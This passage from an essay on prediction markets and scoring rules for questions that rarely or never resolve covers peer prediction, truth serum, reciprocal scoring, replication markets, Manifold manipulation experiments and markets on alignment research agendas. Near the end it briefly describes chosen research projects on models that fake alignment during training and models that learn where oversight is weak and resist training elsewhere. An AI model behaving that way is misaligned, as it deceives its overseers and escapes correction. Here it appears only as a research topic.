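The M/N figure leaves out manipulators who report earlier, though. In the theory, later forecasters treat every believable report as honest evidence, so an early lie affects the final report even if a trusted person makes that report honestly. If the agenda was a waste of money and each person's evidence points the right way 70% of the time, five supporters who falsely claim favourable evidence cancel out the evidence of about twelve honest forecasters on average. This hardly matters in a group of sixty, but in a group of seventeen it leaves the final report close to the market's opening probability.

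The critic's other concern is whether later forecasters will know more than earlier ones. If nobody expects new evidence, there is little point in paying people to predict future opinions. On the question "Will AI destroy humanity?", the critic sees some value in a self-resolving market if weak evidence accumulates for years before AI becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity. If AI kills everyone before anyone has learned anything new, the market can't reward the people who expected it. The charity would therefore need to spread the reports over several years, so that later forecasters can see whether other laboratories took up the agenda's methods. But early forecasters would then bear the cost of waiting for their money.

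Shared mistakes can defeat the design even if everybody is honest. Suppose most forecasters admire the agenda because its method did well on a popular benchmark, and the probability stands at 0.85. One researcher has discovered that the benchmark is flawed and puts the probability at 0.20. She expects later forecasters to trust the benchmark and the final report to be 0.90. In a market that paid on the truth, she would expect to earn 105 by reporting 0.20. Under this design, she would expect to lose 113 by reporting 0.20 and earn about 1 by reporting 0.90. In theory, her report of 0.20 would be enough to convince the others that she knew something, but in practice they would see only an unexplained outlier.

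*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes a market where traders can submit their beliefs, the evidence behind them, or both. The market can settle itself once it has collected a set number of pieces of evidence. It draws the answer at random, giving better odds to the option that more of the evidence supports. Suppose 60 of 100 pieces favour the agenda and 40 count against it. If the formula's temperature is set to 0.1, "yes" has an 88% chance of being drawn. If a trader hides an unfavourable piece and a favourable one takes its place, the chance rises only to 90%, so hiding it gains her little.

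The main example is deciding which language model is better at a task, where each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer. A research agenda is harder to divide this way because someone has to decide whether a failed replication counts against the whole agenda or only one paper. The evidence may also be lopsided, since people who admire an agenda run more experiments on it. But even if the resulting benchmark is flawed, other traders can inspect it, which they can't do with a bare probability.

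### Asking reviewers about one another

Peer prediction has reviewers report separately rather than in sequence, and pays each according to how well her report predicts that of another reviewer chosen at random. Lehmann traces the method to a 2005 paper by Miller and two co-authors.

Suppose 30% of agendas like this one are worth funding, and a reviewer forms a favourable opinion of 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. The chance that another reviewer's opinion is favourable is then 57% if hers is favourable and 35% if hers is unfavourable. The charity asks her only for her opinion, converts it into the matching forecast, and scores that forecast against the other reviewer's opinion with the logarithmic rule. With b = 100, giving her real opinion earns her about 9 more on average than giving the opposite one, as long as the other reviewer is honest.

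Reviewers can earn even more by agreeing on an answer in advance. If the charity adds a constant 100 to every score, honest reviewers average 33 each. If they all say "worth funding" regardless of their opinions, each gets 43, and if they all say "not worth funding", each gets 56. Lehmann reports that players in one laboratory game quickly learned to coordinate this way.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out that the scheme also fails if reviewers' opinions are unrelated. If one reviewer checks the agenda's mathematics and another checks whether any AI company would use it, one opinion may not help predict the other. A reviewer then does as well by always giving the same answer as by answering honestly.

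The charity in this example also has to know how common good agendas are and how reliable its reviewers are. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) relaxes the assumption that everyone starts from the same beliefs, and shows that honesty can remain approximately the best policy if the pool is large and its members' starting beliefs all come from the same distribution. A reviewer then doesn't know whose beliefs will determine her score, so a lie that would fool one person isn't worth telling. This result might suit a scheme with thousands of AI reviewers better than one with twelve human specialists.

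To compare several agendas, the charity could ask reviewers to rank them. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026) proposes paying each reviewer according to how many pairs she puts in the same order as a randomly chosen peer. If she ranks three agendas A, B, C and her peer ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two of the three pairs. Under several standard models of how people form rankings, an honest ranking gives her the best chance of a high score if the other reviewers are honest too. But the agenda that honest reviewers rank highest may still have been a waste of money.

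### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004, doesn't require the charity to know the reviewers' starting beliefs. It asks each reviewer two questions: whether the agenda was worth funding, and what share of the other reviewers will say that it was. She earns more if her answer to the first question turns out to be more common than the reviewers collectively predicted. Her score for that answer is

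> ln(actual share giving her answer / predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. She also earns points for predicting the shares accurately.

The scheme relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. In the earlier example, reviewers who like the agenda predict that 57% of the panel will like it, while those who dislike it predict 35%. If the agenda was good, 80% of a large panel says "yes" and the predicted share is 52%. "Yes" is more common than predicted, so those who said it score +0.44. If the agenda was bad, 30% say "yes" against a predicted 41%, and they score −0.31. A reviewer who likes the agenda therefore does best by saying so.

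A minority can also outscore the majority. Suppose 20% of the panel know about the flawed benchmark and correctly predict that 20% will say "no". The others predict only 5%. The predicted share is then about 7%, so the people who know about the flaw score +1.11, while the majority scores −0.14. This is an advantage over a market that pays by the final report. It disappears if nobody on the panel has noticed the flaw, or if the majority already knows about the dissenters and considers them wrong.

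The original scheme needs a large panel because it compares predictions with the actual share of the panel that gave each answer. Later versions work with two or three people. As with peer prediction, reviewers can sometimes do at least as well by colluding as by being honest.

Lehmann also describes choice-matching, which pairs the unanswerable question with one that will have an answer. The charity could ask reviewers whether the agenda was worth funding and how likely an independent laboratory is to reproduce its main result by 2028. A reviewer's pay depends partly on the accuracy of her own replication forecast and partly on the accuracy of the forecasts from reviewers who gave the same answer as her about the agenda. If she doubts the agenda and expects the other doubters to make better forecasts, she should join them by answering honestly. This works only if opinions about the agenda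 are correlated with opinions about the replication. A reviewer who thinks the result is sound but useless has no reason to join the doubters.

### Predicting another group's forecast

Reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, divides forecasters at random into groups. Each group earns more the closer its median forecast is to another group's. If one group's median for "this agenda was worth funding" is 0.35 and the other's is 0.55, both earn less because of the 20-point gap.

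A group's median is usually more accurate than a single person's forecast because individual errors partly cancel out. If forecasters expect the other group to work hard and get close to the truth, their own best estimate of the truth is also a good prediction of that group's median. Colluding is also harder for two groups than for two people.

Forecasters still have a reason to withhold information that only they have. Lehmann describes a game that pays two players for describing a picture in the same words. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because her partner probably won't know the species. Likewise, a forecaster who knows about an unpublished failed replication may put the probability at 0.15 but expect the other group, which hasn't heard of it, to say 0.60. She then earns more by helping her own group reach 0.60.

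When the groups come from the same pool, the scoring doesn't penalize a mistake that everyone makes. If both groups trust the flawed benchmark, their medians agree and both receive full marks. The charity could reduce this risk by comparing alignment researchers with, say, engineers who have no stake in the field. But the researchers would then earn the most by predicting what the engineers think, even when the researchers know better.

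### Investigating a random sample

The charity could also base some payments on the truth, or at least on something closer to it. Suppose it has made fifty grants and asks forecasters about all of them. It then picks five at random, hires investigators to study them thoroughly, and pays forecasters according to the verdicts. It refunds bets on the other forty-five.

Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when a forecast only might be checked, just as it does when a market rarely resolves. The incentive to be honest doesn't depend on what other forecasters do, and reviewers gain nothing by agreeing on a number. The charity also knows the exact chance of a check, so it can scale up the stakes by the right amount. If it draws the five grants to be checked as soon as the forecasts are in, only the people who bet on those grants have to wait.

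This helps the researcher who found the flaw in the benchmark. She puts the chance of a favourable verdict at 0.20, so she expects to earn about 105 by moving the probability from 0.85 to 0.20 if the charity investigates that grant. The chance of an investigation is one in ten, so her expected earnings are 10.5 before any scaling.

Settling the other forty-five grants by the final report to avoid so many refunds would be a mistake. She would then expect to gain 10.5 from the possible investigation but lose 102 from the possible comparison with her misinformed colleagues. She could expect to profit from reporting honestly only if the charity investigated more than half of its grants.

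The investigators can rerun experiments, find out whether anyone used the results and compare the grant with others of the same size. But they can't check whether the research will make a much more capable AI system safe, so they have to rely on judgement for that part of the question. This gives forecasters a reason to predict the investigators' opinions. If the investigators share the field's mistaken assumptions, a forecaster who knows better will lose money by betting against those assumptions.

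## What experiments with rare or missing resolution found

Experimenters need to know the right answers to judge whether a payment scheme produces good forecasts, so they mostly test schemes for unanswerable questions on questions that can eventually be answered. Forecasters who do well on those may behave differently when they know that nobody will ever check their answers, as with the question of whether an alignment agenda was worth funding.

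### Settling a market without the answer

If a market pays by its closing price, any price that traders agree on is an equilibrium, so theory alone can't predict which one they will choose. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, propose a "face value" hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the question's content is the only thing every trader can expect the others to notice, so a convention of answering it sincerely should arise. Trading should then look the same as in a market that pays on the truth.

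Researchers compared the two kinds of market in a laboratory and found that trading can be "highly similar". They call the experiment a case study. It shows that the convention can arise but doesn't measure how often it will.

To test self-resolution, organisers have to tell traders the payment rule before trading starts. Suppose the organisers of a replication market, where people bet on whether a published result will hold up when the study is repeated, pay at the final prices only because the replications ran late. Even if those prices later prove accurate, they are not evidence for self-resolution, because the traders expected the replications to decide their pay and so had the usual reason to bet honestly.

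Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for matching another group's forecast. As Lehmann describes the trial, 1,284 people recruited through the website Prolific took part in ten forecasting tasks and were randomly assigned to one of three schemes. The first offered no reward for accuracy, and the second used a proper scoring rule. Under the third, participants learned that they would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of a separate team of "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasting. The third group made significantly more accurate forecasts than the first.

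The trial left out the circular part of the method, though, because the researchers scored the superforecasters against what happened, not on how well they matched anyone else's forecasts. Participants didn't know this, but they may well have assumed that superforecasters would be close to the truth, which would have made predicting the superforecasters' forecasts much the same task as predicting the event.

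People recruited online probably knew little that the superforecasters had missed. The trial therefore can't show what happens to someone like the researcher who has found a flaw in a popular benchmark and expects the other group not to know about it.

In a second study, Karger and colleagues used reciprocal scoring to estimate how various policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. This is the kind of causal question the method is meant for. But nobody can observe how many people would have died under policies that governments didn't adopt, so the study shows only that people can use the method on such questions, not that their answers were right.

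Lehmann also covers two tests of a related scheme, which scores each forecast against a combination of other people's forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues tried it on unlikely events, where it produced more accurate forecasts than simply asking people and did about as well as a scoring rule based on the true outcomes. Court and colleagues asked people to predict the box office revenue of Australian films and paid them more for answers close to the median. The participants beat random guessing but were much more accurate on other questions that paid according to the truth, though those questions may have been easier.

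A different comparison comes from SCORE, a programme in which the US defence research agency DARPA set out to rate the credibility of thousands of social science findings. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020) describes its opening round, in which forecasters predicted what share of findings would replicate overall, in each field and in each period. They first answered a survey that paid according to other forecasters' reports. The scoring rule uses those reports as a rough substitute for the actual replication rates, estimates the substitute's bias, and corrects each score for it. A week later, a market opened that would pay according to the actual rates once they were known.

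The two methods gave nearly the same forecasts. The survey average was 49% and the market price 47% for all findings together, 58% and 57% for economics, and 42% and 41% for psychology. Across the twelve questions, the correlation between the two methods was 0.96. This agreement is weaker evidence for paying forecasters without knowing the truth than it looks, because 64% of the traders had already formed their opinions while taking the survey, and participants were not randomly assigned to a method.

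Lehmann concludes that the evidence doesn't yet justify using such schemes in science, policy or business. He mainly blames their complexity. A payment rule can't encourage honesty in people who don't understand how their answers affect their pay, and most of these rules are very hard to explain. Karger and colleagues avoided the problem by giving participants the general idea and some examples instead of the exact rule. Alignment researchers could probably follow the formulas, but they would also be better at finding exploits.

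### Three thousand claims and a few dozen answers

In SCORE's main markets, forecasters traded on about 3,000 claims from papers in the social and behavioural sciences between mid-2019 and mid-2020, in monthly rounds of about 300. According to Gordon and colleagues, the plan was to test only about 5% of the claims by replication. Forecasters bet with free play money, but *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019) promised more than $100,000 in real payouts, to be shared among the most accurate of an expected 500 forecasters.

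*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* checks the forecasts against 37 independent replications. The markets and their accompanying surveys correctly predicted 73% of the outcomes. In random pairs of one claim that replicated and one that didn't, the claim that replicated had the higher forecast 76% of the time. A second team, repliCATS, had people discuss the claims in structured groups instead of trading. It correctly predicted 68% of the outcomes and ranked the pairs correctly as often as the markets and surveys did.

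The 73% is based on only 37 results, so the long-run rate could easily be anywhere between 59% and 87%. Still, forecasters produced useful estimates even though most of their bets would never count.

A smaller project used the scaled payments that Chen and colleagues proposed for decision markets. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues gave 162 social scientists $50 worth of tokens each to trade on 41 published experiments. The traders knew that the team would repeat the twelve studies with the highest final prices, the twelve with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the other seventeen. The team divided payoffs by each study's chance of selection. Each of the seventeen had a 2-in-17 chance, so if one was drawn, a correct bet on it paid 8.5 times as much as the same bet on a study certain to be repeated.

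Ten of the twelve studies with the highest prices replicated, compared with four of the twelve with the lowest prices and neither of the two chosen at random. The correlation between prices and results was 0.51, which Holzmeister and colleagues call "suggestive evidence" because it did not meet their strict threshold for significance.

Random selection did little harm in this case because the team wanted to know whether studies would replicate, and it learned something from each one it repeated. Creating the same incentive would do far more harm if a charity had to fund the worse project or a laboratory had to release the more dangerous model. The experiment also had no comparison market without scaled payments, so it can't show whether scaling made anyone more honest.

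Other replication projects tested nearly every claim in their markets, which provides a rough benchmark. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covers classic studies in psychology and decision making. Traders expected 70% to replicate, and 57% did. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* (Viganola, Buckles and colleagues, 2021) covers 22 new hypotheses on how groups innovate. The average price was 0.58, but experiments supported only six of the hypotheses.

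| Markets | Claims with results | How well prices did |
|---|---|---|
| SCORE | 37 of about 3,000 | 73% on the right side |
| Holzmeister and colleagues | 26 of 41 | correlation 0.51 |
| Four earlier projects | 104 of 111 | 73% on the right side, correlation 0.58 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | 28 of 28 | correlation 0.43 |
| Viganola and colleagues | 22 of 22 | 50% on the right side, correlation 0.31 |

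Rare testing did no visible harm. SCORE's markets did as well as those in earlier projects, and the market that did worst paid on every question. That market had only 39 traders, but it probably also mattered that its questions were about new hypotheses rather than replications. Viganola and colleagues point out that the strength of the original statistical result is a good clue to whether a study will replicate, and a new hypothesis has no original result. Most questions about alignment are more like new hypotheses, so results from replication markets may overstate how well specialists would do on them.

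### Why the replication markets were an easy case

In the formulas for rare resolution, a trader's reward shrinks along with q, the chance that the market pays according to the truth, but SCORE's prize fund didn't shrink. If $100,000 had depended on all 3,000 claims, about $33 would have depended on each. Because only 5% of claims were tested, about $670 depended on each tested claim. A fixed prize therefore raises the stakes per tested claim automatically, without requiring extra collateral from forecasters. The sponsor of a refunding market has to increase the stakes to get the same effect.

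Forecasters in these projects traded with money or tokens that the organisers had given them. They couldn't have put their tokens in a bond, so they had no reason to stay out of a market whose price was only slightly wrong. The long wait for results might have bored or annoyed them, but they gave up no bond interest by waiting. A person who puts $1,000 of her own savings into a market on AGI could have earned that interest instead.

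The number of claims also helped. At a 5% testing rate, someone who traded on a full round of 300 could expect about 15 of her bets to count, and it was almost certain that some would. In a single market with q = 0.05, she would have a 95% chance of a refund. The average return per bet is the same in both cases, but anyone who dislikes uncertainty would much prefer the first. A sponsor who wants forecasts on alignment could copy this by asking many questions at once, but only if the questions depended on different conditions. Fifty markets conditional on AGI by 2040 would all be refunded if AGI had not arrived by then.

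In theory, rare payment should discourage research more than it discourages honesty. The most successful trader in SCORE, who finished first in six of the ten market rounds, spent about two and a half minutes on each of 2,578 papers. That fits the theory, but the workload could also explain it, because nobody could have closely studied all 300 papers in a three-week round, however likely each was to pay. The trader's success also suggests that a quick look is enough to spot many weak papers, which would explain why low effort did so little damage.

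A quick look would be less useful for judging an alignment agenda. A reader can spot a bad psychology paper from a small sample or a surprising claim, but may need weeks to find the flaws in a theoretical argument about future AI systems.

### Small pushes that last for months

The theory also predicts that false prices will persist when traders gain little by correcting them. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on 817 Manifold markets, many of them about AI. For each market, they randomly chose whether to buy "yes" shares until the price rose by five percentage points, buy "no" shares until it fell by five points, or leave it alone. Moving a price never cost them more than 200 mana, then worth $2.

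The researchers chose the direction of the pushes at random, so without them the first two groups should have had the same average price. Any remaining gap between the two averages measures how much of the false information stayed in the prices.

| Time since the push | Gap between the groups | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | none |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
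| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

More than half of an arbitrary price change remained after two months. Earlier work had suggested that the effects of manipulation disappear quickly. In Camerer's 1998 experiment with racetrack bets, for instance, the effect seemed to vanish within about twenty minutes. But horse races are over soon, bettors have seen many of them, and Camerer cancelled his bets before the races.

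Rasooly and Rozzi offer two explanations for why traders don't fully restore the old price. Traders dislike risk and have limited funds, which limits how much they buy. They may also treat the price as information and change their own opinions to match it. In their simulations, eleven traders with widely differing beliefs undo about 40% of a five-point push if they don't learn from the price at all. Traders who adopt the market price as their own belief undo none of it.

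Part of the problem is that traders earn little by correcting a small error. Under the logarithmic rule with b = 100, a trader who knows that the right price is 0.50 and finds it at 0.55 can expect to earn only 0.5 by moving it back. Having to wait for the money weakens the incentive further. If she could earn 4% a year elsewhere and the market was sure to pay in a year, she would stop at about 0.52. The experiment can't separate these reasons from the ones that Rasooly and Rozzi give, but all of them would make errors more likely to persist.

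The pushes faded faster in markets with more traders. After a week, traders had undone 33% of the push in markets with at least the median number of traders, compared with 17% in the rest. They had undone 47% in markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, compared with 23% elsewhere. The second difference might be due to chance, but it makes sense, because a trader who can look up another forecast has less reason to trust a strange price. Traders usually can't find another forecast for an obscure question about an alignment agenda.

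Play money doesn't explain the result, because users could turn mana into charitable donations during the experiment and cared about its value. In the week after Manifold announced that it would cut the exchange rate by 90%, while the old rate still applied, the value of donations to the most popular charity fund rose more than 200-fold.

Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment on 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars. This time they moved prices by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. They had decided in advance to record prices for only a week because the sample was small. Prices in the "yes" group stayed above those in the "no" group on every day they recorded. Among markets with trades in the previous 24 hours, traders reversed about 43% of the price change, compared with 51% in similar play-money markets.

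These results probably understate the problem for alignment questions. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets with fewer than ten traders and those that wouldn't resolve by the end of 2025. They thought very long-run markets might be easier to manipulate but were less typical of other platforms. They also made only one trade in each market, whereas a manipulator could trade again whenever the price began to recover.

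The experiment tested five-point price changes, which look plausible enough that traders may not notice anything wrong, so it doesn't show that anybody can set any price. The bet on Gretchen Whitmer's market in 2024 was close to that size, moving the price by six points. Rasooly and Rozzi expect very large pushes to look less credible and therefore to fade more. Traders might respond much faster to a push from 0.60 to 0.90 on a safety project.

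### Coins, games and refunds

Refunds can distort a price even when many people are trading and nobody is trying to mislead them. Dynomight's coin puzzle predicts this for decision markets in which news may arrive before the choice. The Manifold user Bolton Bailey turned the puzzle into real markets. The choice was between an ordinary coin with a 60% chance of heads and a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads, and traders would learn whether the trick coin always landed heads before the market closed.

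Traders soon pushed the trick coin to about 90%. Another user opened more markets based on the first ones to try to correct the prices, but the large gap remained.

Even at that high price, traders could expect to gain about six cents a share, since they would get a refund if the trick coin always landed tails. Because they understood this refund rule, the price was a useless estimate of the coin's chance of landing heads. More sophisticated traders would have pushed it even closer to 1.

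The coin markets used one pair of coins whose odds everybody knew, and the rules guaranteed a reveal. They show that traders will act on a refund rule when its effect is large and easy to see, but not how often real decisions have this structure. In a market on whether a laboratory should pause training, the same incentive could exist without anybody having written it into the rules, and traders might respond to it only partly. A reader would then have no simple way to correct the price.

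Decision markets did better in a later game on Manifold. A user called Tumbles played rock-paper-scissors against the site. In each round, Tumbles locked in a move, and traders then bet on whether Manifold would win the match if it played rock, paper or scissors. Manifold played the option with the highest price, and bets on the other two resolved N/A. Tumbles could bet too, except in the last twelve hours of a round.

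Manifold won by four rounds to three. A player who chose moves at random would win half of such matches, so the result is no evidence that the markets were informative. The match mostly shows that a site can run a series of decision markets against an opponent with inside information without the process breaking down.

### A trial with real grants

Optimism is a cryptocurrency organisation whose technology connects a group of blockchains called the Superchain. From March to June 2025, it used a decision market to award grants, in a trial described in its *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*. Forecasters predicted how much each of 22 projects would increase the value of the assets deposited on the Superchain over 84 days. The five projects with the highest forecasts each received 100,000 of Optimism's OP tokens. Optimism's Grants Council separately picked five projects from the same list.

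The market and the council agreed on two projects. Of the three that each chose alone, the market's did better by about $32.5 million in total. Most of the difference came from one project, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. Among all the projects either side picked, the market chose the two best performers and the worst one. With three projects on each side, a single different choice could have reversed the result.

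The forecasts were far too high. A Grants Council member who replied to the findings calculated that the market had predicted a total increase of about $239 million for its five winners. The actual increase was about $31 million, so the average error was more than $40 million per project. Yet the forecasts for the fifth project, which got a grant, and the sixth, which didn't, both rounded to $41.2 million. Overestimating every project by the same amount wouldn't have changed the ranking, but the project with the highest forecast, Rocket Pool at $59 million, ended with no Superchain deposits, apparently because people had misunderstood what would count.

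Optimism suggests several reasons for the inflated numbers. Forecasters used play money, so they lost no real money by exaggerating. Projects that wanted a grant had an incentive to raise their own forecasts. The market's starting figure of 50 million tokens may also have influenced estimates. All of these explanations are plausible, and the trial's data can't be used to separate their effects.

Free play money also gave people a reason to create fake accounts. Each newcomer received 50 tokens for signing up, so someone with a hundred convincing accounts could have had a hundred times as much influence. People who stake their own cash gain nothing by splitting it between accounts. Optimism removed 4,122 suspected bots and kept 430 forecasters, who made 5,898 trades.

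The same council member thought the council was a poor comparison because it had received little more than a list of names, without the detailed plans it normally uses to make decisions. The member had left some votes blank, and proposed comparing the market with a random choice instead. Optimism replied that it had advised the council to run its usual process. Either way, the council lacked its usual information, so beating it wouldn't be much of an achievement for the market.

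Optimism could measure success in dollars after twelve weeks, and traders still misunderstood the measure for the project they ranked first. Alignment has a more serious problem, because a charity that asked which safety project would most reduce the risk from AI could not measure the answer that soon. It would have to use a substitute, such as citations or a benchmark score, and project teams would have a reason to aim for that substitute.

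### Varying q alone

None of these experiments varied only q. In SCORE, the prize for each tested claim rose as testing became rarer. Holzmeister and colleagues scaled payments to cancel the effect of rare selection. Rasooly and Rozzi changed the price but not the chance of resolution. These experiments therefore don't test the theory's central prediction, that an honest forecaster will stay honest as q falls but do less research.

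These experiments also didn't test the prediction that a false price costs less to maintain when markets rarely pay, because none compared how long the same push survives at a high and a low q. Random pushes survived in markets that were mostly likely to resolve within two years, so a false price can last even when payment isn't rare.

There is slightly more evidence on delay. In Maresca's simulation, which varied only the waiting time, delay had a small effect on prices, but all the traders were language models. The human experiments mostly gave people something to trade with, so participants didn't bear the cost of tying up their own savings for years.

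An experimenter could isolate the effect of q by using claims that somebody was going to test anyway. She would tell one group of forecasters that every result will count towards their pay, and a second group that only a random tenth will. Both groups would earn the same amount for a correct forecast on a claim that counts, after the same wait. She could then compare their accuracy on all the claims, including those that paid nothing.

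If rare payment reduced the share of correct forecasts from 73% to 63%, an experiment would need about 340 tested claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. That is roughly nine times as many as the SCORE markets had. Recording how long people spend on each claim would be cheaper, because a drop in effort should be visible before any study is repeated.

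## How markets on alignment and AGI have been settled

Anyone who writes a market on alignment has to decide in advance what will count as an answer and who will give it. Two alignment markets on Manifold closed within a year of opening because of a single clause in their rules. A more popular one is set to close in 2200.

### One person's verdict after four years

In 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth looked through Manifold's AI questions for anything that could guide his work. Nearly all were about when AI would reach some level of ability, and another such forecast wouldn't change what he chose to study. He wanted to know which recent papers on the inner workings of AI models would still look correct and valuable in a year or two, and whether certain abstract mathematics would ever apply to real systems. He hoped other researchers would open markets on how important they themselves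 would find a given topic in three years, and promise to resolve them.

The Manifold user tailcalled answered the request by opening markets on several research programmes, all due on 20 October 2026. In *Will tailcalled think that the Natural Abstractions alignment research program has achieved*, tailcalled promised to decide whether the programme had produced any important results since the market opened, and would probably consult respected researchers such as Wentworth or Steven Byrnes unless the answer was obvious. Wentworth had also suggested narrower questions, such as how tractable each programme would seem or how much later work would build on it. tailcalled agreed in principle, but Manifold allowed only five free markets.

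A June 2026 list of tailcalled's markets includes five of this kind, all still open.

| Research programme | Price of "yes" | Traders | Mana traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief State Geometry | 24% | 24 | 3,000 |
| Brain-Like AGI | 22% | 20 | 10,000 |
| Shard Theory | 14% | 22 | 4,000 |
| Natural Abstractions | 13% | 31 | 8,000 |
| Infrabayesianism | 10% | 22 | 4,000 |

Few people traded in the five markets. A market by tailcalled on whether "yeet" would become a keyword in the programming language Rust had 78 traders, more than twice as many as any of the five. Another, on whether tailcalled would create a market with at least 100 traders that year, attracted 18,000 mana.

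In September 2024, the Natural Abstractions market stood at 27%, with 29 traders and 6,192 mana traded. By June 2026 the price had halved, although only two more traders had joined and about 2,000 more mana had been traded, worth less than $3 at the 2024 exchange rate. The fall may reflect a loss of confidence in the programme, but a single user could also have caused it. A user who had subsidised the market complained that nobody seemed to respond to the incentive, and was tempted to push the price to an extreme to see whether anyone was paying attention.

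Wentworth believed that alignment markets lacked good questions more than good answers. The thin trading suggests that they lack good answers too, since a research programme takes weeks to understand and no trader could have earned enough in these markets to justify the time.

The easiest way to research this market was to learn the views of its judge, tailcalled, whose opinion determines the payout. One trader considered betting 15,000 mana on "no" if the price reached 38%, or 50,000 at 50%, but wanted to talk to tailcalled about the programme first. tailcalled had made that opinion easier to predict by publishing a starting view that the programme seemed stuck and had produced no real news for about half a year. tailcalled also doubted that researchers could extract the concepts they were looking for without changing how neural networks are built. Needing such changes would be hard to reconcile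 with the programme's premise that any method of learning should arrive at the same concepts.

The choice of advisers is awkward because Wentworth leads the Natural Abstractions programme, and tailcalled might ask him whether his own work was important. Wentworth may well answer honestly, and tailcalled can discount his answer, but traders have to forecast how much tailcalled will discount it.

Another user asked what would happen if the researchers moved on to something else. tailcalled replied that pointing to a good new direction would count as an important achievement, but a change unrelated to the programme might not. In a doubtful case, tailcalled would ask the researcher whether the programme had prompted the change. This reply makes "yes" somewhat more likely than a trader who had not read the comments might guess from the title.

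A trader also has to consider whether the judge will still be active after four years. The record so far is good. Of the forty markets on the June 2026 list, tailcalled had resolved nineteen, including every one whose title gave a date that had passed. For these five, q is probably close to 1 if it means the chance that tailcalled rules at all, but nobody can estimate it if it means the chance that a bet pays according to the actual value of the research.

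One LessWrong user proposed using such verdicts to award grants. Markets would forecast whether Yudkowsky, Wentworth or another respected researcher would approve of each proposal, and a funder would support the proposals with the highest prices. The researchers would then evaluate a random subset of the proposals, funded or not, and the other markets would resolve N/A. If they evaluated ten proposals out of a hundred, q would be 0.1 for every market, whatever the funder chose. A trader therefore couldn't void a losing bet by changing the funder's decision, as she can when only the market on the chosen option counts. The funder would still rely on predictions of a few people's taste, but it would get them within weeks, and those people would have to read only a tenth of the proposals.

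### Forty-five questions about nine projects

In October 2025, Geodesic, an AI safety start-up, used decision markets on Manifold to choose three projects for Mentorship for Alignment Research Students, a training programme in Cambridge, England. It wanted the markets to use measures that anyone could check. Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025) describes the trial as, to the company's knowledge, the first public use of futarchy to choose specific research projects.

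Mentors had drafted nine proposals in groups of three, two and four. Traders bet on five yes/no outcomes for each proposal, and Geodesic picked the proposal with the highest average price in each group. According to Geodesic, the timeline started on 1 December 2025, which gives the following dates.

| Outcome | Last possible date | When it resolves N/A |
|---|---|---|
| A post on the forum LessWrong within 6 months, with at least 50 upvotes in its first month | 1 July 2026 | Project not chosen |
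| At least 150 upvotes in the post's first month | 1 July 2026 | Project not chosen, or first outcome is "no" |
| A paper on the preprint site arXiv within 9 months | 1 September 2026 | Project not chosen |
| Acceptance at one of three top machine learning conferences within 6 months of uploading the paper | 1 March 2027 | Project not chosen, or no paper |
| At least 10 citations within a year of uploading the paper | 1 September 2027 | Project not chosen, or no paper |

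Thirty of the 45 questions were bound to resolve N/A because they concerned projects that Geodesic would reject. Another nine could resolve N/A later because they depended on an earlier success.

Suppose a trader bets on whether a paper from the group of four will get ten citations, before the prices favour any project. If the project has a one-in-four chance of selection and the team then has a 60% chance of producing a paper, the chance q that the bet ever counts is 0.25 × 0.6 = 15%. It is 20% in the group of three and 30% in the group of two. Under the logarithmic market maker with b = 100, honestly moving the price from 0.40 to 0.60 has an expected profit of 8.1 if the bet is certain to count, but only 1.2 if q is 0.15.

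Geodesic reduced this problem by planning to close trading and choose among the projects after two weeks, so that most of the refunds would come early. Suppose a trader believes the chance of ten citations is 60% and could earn 4% a year elsewhere. If every refund came at the citation deadline, she would have no reason to trade at any price between 0.40 and 0.74. With refunds after two weeks for rejected projects, and at the paper deadline for a chosen project without a paper, that range shrinks to 0.54–0.64.

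The three chosen projects were Goal Crystallisation, Exploring More Metacognitive Capabilities, and Model Organisms Resisting Generalisation. The first is about whether models that pretend to be aligned during training keep their original goals, and the second is about whether language models can monitor their own predictions. The third tests whether a model can learn where humans oversee it well and resist applying its training elsewhere. JasonB, one of the organisers, announced that the markets on these projects would stay locked until someone could measure each outcome. Traders therefore couldn't sell early, and those who had bet on citations might have to wait almost two years. The lock does help anyone studying the trial, because nobody could move the prices after the decision, so the final prices show what traders believed when Geodesic used them.

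The first three outcomes had definite answers by 1 September 2026 at the latest, while acceptance and citations can stay undecided into 2027. Even complete results would give at most fifteen outcomes to compare with the prices. They also couldn't show whether the markets had picked the best projects, because Geodesic didn't set up a comparison group.

In Geodesic's rules, the wording of the second outcome doesn't match its N/A rule. As worded, the outcome depends on whether the team's post, if there is one, gains 150 upvotes. But it resolves N/A whenever the first outcome is "no", which includes a post with only 30 upvotes. Suppose the team posts in time, half of such posts reach 50 upvotes, and one in ten reaches 150. Two honest, well-informed traders could then give different estimates. One who relies on the wording would put the chance at 10%, while one who relies on the N/A rule would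 put it at 20%, because posts with fewer than 50 upvotes no longer count as failures.

The N/A rule also mentions a sixth outcome that doesn't exist, and the announcement gave the closing date as Monday 12 October, though 12 October was a Sunday. These smaller errors need not matter in an experiment among friendly researchers, but on a real-money exchange, traders with opposing positions could have argued about either of them.

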